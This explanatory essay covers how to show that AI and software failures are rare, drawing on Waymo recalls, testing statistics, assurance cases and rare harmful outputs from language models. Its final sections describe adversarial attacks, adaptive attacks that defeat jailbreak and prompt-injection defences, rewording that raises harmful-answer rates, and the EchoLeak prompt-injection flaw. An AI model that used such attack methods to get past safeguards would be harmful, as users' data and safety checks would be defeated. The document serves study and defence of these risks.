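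In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) used real records instead of deleted ones to compare the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with five versions of three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The physics-based forecast had smaller errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast range, although AI models had already overtaken physics-based ones on many standard measures. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their temperature errors grew as temperatures went further past the old record.

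These results concern AI models introduced in 2022 and 2023, and a later model with different training might do better. They also show only that the physics-based forecast was the better of the two, not that it is reliable. A weather service can run both kinds of model and rely more on the physics-based one when a record looks possible. It should not wait for the AI model to predict a record before doing so, because a model that understates records will tend to miss those cases.

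### Rare for a driver, routine for a fleet

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating how the cars behave near school buses, it had a report of one incident. In the document that opened the inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA said that similar incidents had very likely already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

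The table shows what that mileage does to rare events. It assumes a private driver who covers 13,000 miles a year.

| An event that happens once every | One driver meets it | A fleet driving 2 million miles a week meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | about every 9 months | 200 times a week |
| 1 million miles | about every 77 years | twice a week |
| 100 million miles | about every 7,700 years | about once a year |

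An event that most drivers never see in their lives can therefore happen to Waymo's cars every week. The situations that Waymo's cars handled badly were more common than that. School buses stop on every school day, road crews close freeways at night and at weekends, and heavy rain floods streets most winters in parts of California. A car may meet such situations often and fail in only a few of them, so how often a situation occurs and how often cars fail in it need separate figures.

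An incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 prompted the investigation. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus and past the stop arm, near students getting off.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car might stop for a school bus, calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

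By this account, the cars recognised the school bus and began to respond correctly, but another rule then overrode that response, so the failure did not happen because a school bus was too unusual to recognise. The rule had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so a good test result from July would not have predicted what the cars did in September.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked the company to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving and leaving. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had done so, citing a letter that listed 19 incidents.

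A later case involved a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The fallback rule had worked until the assistant gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

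On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed their school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, when the company said the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by Atlanta's public schools. In one, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding and that the total count is hidden in the public filing. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

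"Most incidents came after the fix" doesn't establish whether the fix helped, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year then passed before the query. If incidents had continued at a constant weekly rate, about 85% would have come after the fix, ignoring school holidays and changes in the amount of driving. "Most" could mean 55%, which would suggest a large improvement, or 95%, which would suggest that things had got worse. Either way, the later incidents show that the software update had not eliminated the problem.

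### Closed freeways and flooded streets

In 2026, Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) adds that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The stated cause was that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

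Failures came in clusters because the cars run the same software. If one car misreads a closed ramp, the next will probably misread it too, whereas one human driver missing the sign doesn't cause the next driver to miss it. A fleet's record in rare situations can therefore look excellent for months and then get much worse in one evening.

Waymo's recall, filed in June, covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. A copy of the recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), dates the software update from 16 June. In November, California temporarily banned the company's driverless cars from freeways. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026)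 reports that three cars had entered an active construction zone and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles trying to block the road. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. These incidents are evidence that the June update failed only if they happened after it.

Flooding had already led to a recall in the spring. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. As with the school buses, the car had the information it needed but took the wrong action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads where and when flooding was more likely.

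Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Several robotaxis had already caused traffic jams on flooded streets, Campbell (2026) writes in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The Machine Record, an incident register, reports in *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) that the company had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused service at about 11 a.m. It also records that one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere.

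Five days later, Waymo paused the service before more storms and unusually high tides arrived. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel.

### Does pausing count as a reliable response?

Whether the pauses were failures depends on what the service is required to do. If the requirement is that no robotaxi should carry a passenger into floodwater, the pause on 23 November was a sensible way to meet it, but the pause on 18 November came too late for at least two cars and the traffic behind them. If the city requires a taxi service that runs in all weathers, both pauses were failures, though perhaps safe ones, because they left passengers without a ride.

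The answer also depends on what counts as the system. The company decided to pause on 23 November because of forecasts and public warnings, so credit for that decision belongs in a claim about "Waymo's service", not one about "the car's software". Likewise, the remote assistant's mistake in Michigan counts against the service, even though the software's question was reasonable.

Whether stopping is safe also depends on where it happens. A car that waits behind a school bus is obeying the law, but one that waits in the middle of a flooded junction may delay an ambulance. For some systems, no pause is acceptable. The mobile networks that Matthiesen and colleagues study, for example, would fail at their purpose if they shut down in a disaster, because that is when people call for help.

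As with other kinds of abstention, a low failure rate in storms means little unless the company also reports how often the service paused, for how long and with how much warning. The figures should also separate planned pauses from cars that got stuck, so that breakdowns aren't counted as precautions.

### People miss rare things too

People often serve as the fallback for machines and as the standard of comparison, but they also have a poor record with rare events. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

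In some of these misses, the person may have seen the target but pressed "no" out of habit after pressing it many times. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, found it again with more difficult, baggage-like images.

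Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Cancer was still rare among the cases the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the difference.

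The cause resembles the arithmetic of average loss, since a searcher who always answers "no" is right 99% of the time if one picture in a hundred contains a tool. Evans and colleagues suggest that this reluctance to report rare things is probably useful in most of life, though it is harmful in cancer screening. People miss more targets when targets have been scarce in the current job. An image classifier with fixed settings gives the same answer to the same scan whatever came before it, but it may have learned too little from the few examples of a rare target in its training data.

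This makes human supervision a weaker safeguard than it appears. Kroll and Berzins list fatigue, dependence on the automation and loss of practice among the reasons supervisors often miss errors. As a machine improves, its failures become rarer, and its supervisor's job becomes more like the search in which volunteers missed 30% of the tools. The Michigan case illustrates this risk, but nobody has established why the assistant answered "No". Employers can counter the effect by mixing known test cases into the work, much as Evans and colleagues did, and measuring how many their staff catch.

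If AI systems had to be perfect, they would be held to a standard that human drivers and radiologists don't meet either. Matching human performance is a more useful standard, but a claim to meet it needs to specify which people and which task. Waymo said that its November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The company's overall crash record can't show whether this is true, because stopped school buses account for very little of its driving. Texas law also requires every vehicle to stop for these buses and stay stopped, even if other drivers go past.

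A software error can affect thousands of cars in a fleet at once, and one update can correct them all. Unlike a single driver, a fleet should arguably also be judged on how quickly its operator finds such an error and whether the correction works, which is the subject of NHTSA's query.

Waymo's cars could feasibly be compared with human drivers on how often they fail to stop for school buses. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record every vehicle that fails to stop, with or without a driver, which gives the number of violations. To calculate rates, the school district would also need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered and how many stopped buses human drivers encountered on the same streets. Waymo could work out the number for its cars from its logs.

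## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose Waymo's cars stop correctly for 100 school buses in a row. Cars that fail at an average of one bus in 50 would still have about a 13% chance of producing this record. The record therefore limits how common failures can be, but it can't prove that they never happen.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of failure on each use, and suppose the uses are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The probability of n uses with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the limit, take the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

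(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 100 trials, the limit is about 3%. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, at least 95% of such tests would produce a failure. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

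To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million uses without a failure. A system that only just meets the target has a 95% chance of failing at least once during that test, and even a system ten times better has a 26% chance. Developers need either a system much better than the target or a longer test that allows for a few failures.

If a chatbot fails once in a million uses, a person who asks it 20 questions a day will see a failure about once every 137 years, but a service with a billion uses a day will have 1,000 failures a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models already receive billions of queries a day. It would take three billion failure-free tests to show that a service with a billion daily uses averages less than one failure a day.

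The tests must also resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that this is demanding even for a target of one failure in a thousand. Testers must draw cases at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system, and judge every result correctly. If their checks miss half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The trials must also be independent, so three million photographs of the same 1,000 road signs would reveal little about other signs.

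### Driving to Safety

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

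A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. That distance depends on the confidence level. At 50%, which carmakers sometimes use for components, the same formula gives about 64 million miles, and at 99% it gives about 422 million.

These figures assume that nobody dies during the test. Measuring a death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. This number comes from (1.96/0.2)², where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. The table applies both formulas to less severe outcomes.

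| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it | Miles to measure it within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives before self-driving cars went on sale could not by themselves establish how often the cars would kill people. That conclusion still holds, even though fleets have grown. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 200 times as many by June 2026. But Waymo collected those miles by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence arrived after the decision to let the cars on the road.

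### What a clean record says about the future

A buyer may care less about the failure rate than about how long a system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who begins with no view about its failure rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is:

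t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. It has about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000 hours, and the observer can be 95% confident only that it will last another 53.

Requirements for critical software are far stricter than this. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no prior view would have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of running another billion without failure. Prior confidence in the program helps only if it is already strong. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, testers who want a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 would essentially have to believe the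 program met that target before they started.

Repairs make the calculation harder. Each repair may add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce reliability. Good repairs also bring smaller gains as testing goes on, because testers find the common faults first and are left with the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. In tests of one command-and-control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

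Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000. They also tried predicting reliability from how quickly testers had been removing bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

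Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Chatbots are closer to this case than flight controls are, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and generate three million answers without much difficulty. Deciding which answers are failures is harder. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

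A system may be more reliable than anyone can show. Littlewood and Strigini cite US telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. If no one can prove that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, that is therefore not evidence that it fails more often.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes regular comparisons between its cars and human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 55 fewer. These two figures reveal roughly how many such crashes there were. Let W be the number of Waymo crashes and H the number expected from human drivers. Waymo gives the reduction more exactly as 94.82%, so:

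- H − W = 55
- W / H = 1 − 0.9482 = 0.0518

The solution is about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The figures for each city also add up to three, with two crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix, and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

With slightly different luck, the count of three serious crashes could have been one or six. An exact interval for a random count covers every long-run average that could plausibly have produced it. Here the 95% interval runs from 0.62, where three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, to 8.77, where three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by the human figure of 58 gives about 1% and 15%, which means 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes. Less severe crashes are more common, so the same steps give narrower intervals for them.

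| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human figures. They are still strong evidence, because chance could explain the gap in serious crashes only if the human figure were more than six times too high.

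Results for single cities can mislead. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none and human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. Average human drivers would have a 15% chance of also having none. Deaths are also too rare to compare, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, that would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers.

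Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers include people who are drunk or distracted and people in old cars. These are the right benchmarks for judging how the service affects current road safety, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs a stricter comparison. Research with the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

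Some of the counting rules favour human drivers. Police never hear about many human crashes, and Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries but not for serious ones. Another rule may favour Waymo, because a crash counts as serious only if a police report says so, and Waymo lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

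The record covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas with almost no snow, and excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report in July 2026, noted that the cars keep to roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also stops its service in some storms, while the figures for human drivers may include people who drove through them. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would do in Norway.

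Software updates are a more serious problem for anyone using the record to predict future safety. Waymo combines miles from every version of its software since driverless service began. The fleet was driving roughly four million miles a week in the spring of 2026, so a version four weeks old would have covered about 16 million miles. Average human drivers would have three or four serious crashes over that distance. Even if the new version had none, the rule of three would show only that it was at least slightly safer than those drivers. Less severe crashes would reveal a large decline in safety sooner, though perhaps not a fault that appears only around school buses.

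Quartz also reported calls for more independent evaluation, since much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo has made checking easier than most companies do. Federal rules require it to report crashes involving injuries or airbags, it publishes the data behind its calculations, and journals have reviewed its methods. An outside team could still choose different benchmarks and examine the unknown cases. It might well get a figure other than 95%, but it probably wouldn't find 55 unreported serious crashes.

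### Predicting rare outputs from language models

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without using jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But a test with one answer per question would miss rare failures in any model that chooses its words partly at random.

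Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from small tests. They scored each query by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both produced safe answers in a test may have very different scores, such as one in a billion and one in a hundred. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest scores, and larger sets tend to include queries with higher scores.

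Extreme-value theory in statistics describes how the highest value in a sample grows with the size of the sample. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century. Jones and colleagues assume that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor. In the invented example below, the probabilities are written as powers of ten, and the exponent halves at each step.

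| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | forecast |

A tester who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure. The forecast is that among 100,000 queries, there will probably be one that causes a failure about one time in ten. To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues transform the scores so that their pattern becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend it.

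The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. Some errors were large enough to bring the average error on a logarithmic scale to 1.7, a factor of about 50.

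Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

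Jones and colleagues tested the method only on query sets up to about 1,000 times the size of the original test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million, and ten points can't show whether it stays straight that far. They suggest that the method should work at such scales, which is plausible but unproven. The forecasts also assume that future queries will come from the same mix as the test queries. New kinds of users would break that assumption, and so would attackers who adjust their requests after seeing the model's answers.

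Angell and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities themselves. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question once in 10,000 tries, 500 ordinary samples will probably contain none. The researchers therefore use a technique called importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal signals as it runs, and sample from that version instead. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

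Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely from it as from the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The 500 samples contain about 250 harmful answers to base this estimate on. In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates.

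Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. When they asked Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, its chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. A developer who precisely measures the failure rate for one version of a question may still know little about how the model will respond when someone words it differently.

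To predict the risk from new queries, the researchers used 30% of the rewritten questions to forecast results for the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was a fairly easy test because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and many questions probably had versions in both groups, since the researchers split the rewordings at random. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. It relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and the researchers tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

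### What assurance arguments add

Regulators certify aircraft systems for failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that they can do this because engineers examine how a system is designed and built as well as how it performs. The engineers present the results in an assurance case, which consists of a main claim, the smaller claims it depends on, the evidence for each, and an argument connecting them. For a car's sign-reading system, the main claim might be that the car will run a stop sign less than once in ten million junctions. The smaller claims might cover the camera, the training data, the brakes, and what the car does when it can't read a sign.

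With good evidence about a system's design, a clean test record can support much more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that someone with no prior view of a system should give it a 9% chance of running without failure for another ten times as long as it already has. Someone who was 95% sure before testing that the system had no faults should put the chance at 95% or higher, because a system without faults never fails and a clean test can only strengthen the belief. Nearly all of this confidence comes from the design evidence, so the 95% needs a good justification. A developer's past success gives only modest support. Another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas gives a method that has worked on all n past projects an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of working on the next, which is about 92% after ten projects.

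Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that with 95% prior confidence, n failure-free hours justify expecting another 10n without failure. A manufacturer could test a new system for 10,000 hours, release a few copies that will together run for 100,000 hours in their first year, and use that year's record to justify the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised this approach when it rests on tests and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs justified confidence from the start, and that early users face a greater risk than later ones. The argument also depends on the future resembling the past, so each software update has to be justified as well.

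Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can justify such confidence in machine-learning components, because nobody understands these components in enough detail. In any case, a sign reader that gets one sign in 1,000 wrong plainly has faults. They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler systems that catch its errors, ideally systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

Testing two parts of a system separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose a sign reader makes a dangerous error at one junction in 10,000, and a separate guard, which checks a map of known stop signs, misses one in 10,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through at one junction in 100 million. Showing that rate directly would take 300 million failure-free trials, whereas about 30,000 failure-free trials of each part would show that each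 fails less than once in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is often a poor assumption. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs together improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, because some inputs were difficult for all of them. Different AI models can also find the same inputs difficult, such as the question in Humanity's First Exam that 15 of 18 models failed. Suppose that in one of every 100 sign reader errors, roadworks have moved the stop sign and the guard's map is also wrong. Dangerous errors then get through about once in a million junctions, 100 times as often as the first calculation predicted.

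A guard for a car often has to recognise other vehicles and pedestrians, so it may need machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensor and restricting each component to conditions where it works well. Engineers can also design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for British nuclear plants from 1991, which told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants had to get the rest of their safety from separate systems.

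Waymo uses assurance arguments to decide whether each new version of its software is ready, and crash statistics as a check afterwards. This partly answers the objection that the statistics combine old and new software. The process is fallible, since Waymo released a version that led its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

For a chatbot, the guard might be a second model that screens answers before the user sees them. A developer can estimate how often both models fail on ordinary requests, but an attacker can keep searching for a request that gets past both.

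## Deliberate attacks and how resistance to them is measured

An attacker can search for a failure that would almost never happen by chance, and then repeat it. Suppose a sticker on a stop sign can go in any of 1,000 places and carry any of 1,000 patterns, and only one of the million combinations makes the sign-reading software report a speed limit. A tester who tried 100,000 random combinations would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker with a copy of the software who tried 100 combinations a second would find the right one in less than three hours, and could then print the sticker for every stop sign in the city.

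### Worst-case error

For an input x with correct answer y, let A(x) be all the versions of x that the threat model allows an attacker to produce. Let the loss be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

worst-case error = average over inputs x of [ maximum over x′ in A(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ]

An input counts as an error if the attack succeeds with even one version of it. Giving the attacker more freedom makes A(x) larger, so the worst-case error cannot fall.

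Testers can rarely calculate the maximum, because A(x) is too large to search completely. If a photograph has 150,000 colour values and an attacker may move each one up or down by one step, there are 3¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ versions of it. Testers can attack the model and count the inputs they break, which gives a lower limit on the worst-case error. For some models, they can also get an upper limit by proving that no allowed version of a particular input changes the answer. Such a proof is called a certificate. If testers break 40 photographs in 100 and certify another 35, the worst-case error is between 40% and 65%.

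Most published scores come from attacks alone. A low score may mean that the model is strong or that the attacks were weak, and a better attack can later raise the score without any change to the model.

### Adversarial training

Researchers first studied these attacks closely in image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made changes to photographs that people could hardly see but that caused networks to misclassify them. Separately trained networks also misclassified many of the altered photographs, so an attacker could develop an attack on one model and use it on another. By 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues had put stickers on a real stop sign and caused a classifier to misread it in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Developers still use versions of the defences that came out of this work, although the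 networks themselves are long out of date.

In adversarial training, engineers attack a model while they train it. For each photograph, a program searches for the allowed alteration that most increases the model's loss. The engineers then train the model to give the right answer for the altered photograph, and repeat the process as the weights change. They are trying to reduce the average maximum loss in the formula above, whereas ordinary training reduces the average loss on unaltered inputs.

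In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested adversarial training on small photographs in ten categories. An attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary network was 95.2% accurate on unaltered photographs and 3.5% accurate under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87.3%. These results don't guarantee resistance to attacks that the testers didn't try, and a more thorough search for damaging changes could have lowered the 45.8% figure.

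Other defences of the period did much worse under new attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine of them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven worked mainly by making errors harder for the usual search methods to find, and the researchers broke six completely and one partly. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers had defeated most of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, usually more than 90% of the time.

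### What a certificate guarantees

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against small alterations to a photograph, whatever method the attacker uses, even a new one. The system makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. A small alteration can't change the vote much, because the noise largely hides it.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how large an alteration the vote can withstand in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Let σ be the strength of the noise and p the probability that the model gives the winning answer for a noisy copy. The answer stays the same for any alteration smaller than:

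R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. If σ is 0.5 and the winning answer gets 90% of the votes, then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With 99% of the votes, R is 1.16. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%. Certifying one photograph also takes thousands of runs of the model.

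R limits the size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, where black is 0 and white is 1. A sticker that covers a square of 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their three colour values by 0.5 makes an alteration of size √(1,200 × 0.25), or about 17, far more than 0.64. A certificate of this kind therefore doesn't cover the stickers on the stop sign. It also guarantees only that the answer won't change, so it may certify an answer that was already wrong.

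Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of ImageNet photographs against alterations up to a size of 0.5. By 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had raised the figure to 71% by using a second model to remove the noise before classification. Such progress is harder for language models, because engineers need to define A(x) before they can prove anything about it. An attacker can put any text in an email, and nobody has a useful measure of how far one email is from another.

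### Limiting what a misled agent can do

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the target in a prompt injection. An agent receives both its owner's instructions and the attacker's text as words, and has to work out which to follow. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, notes that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

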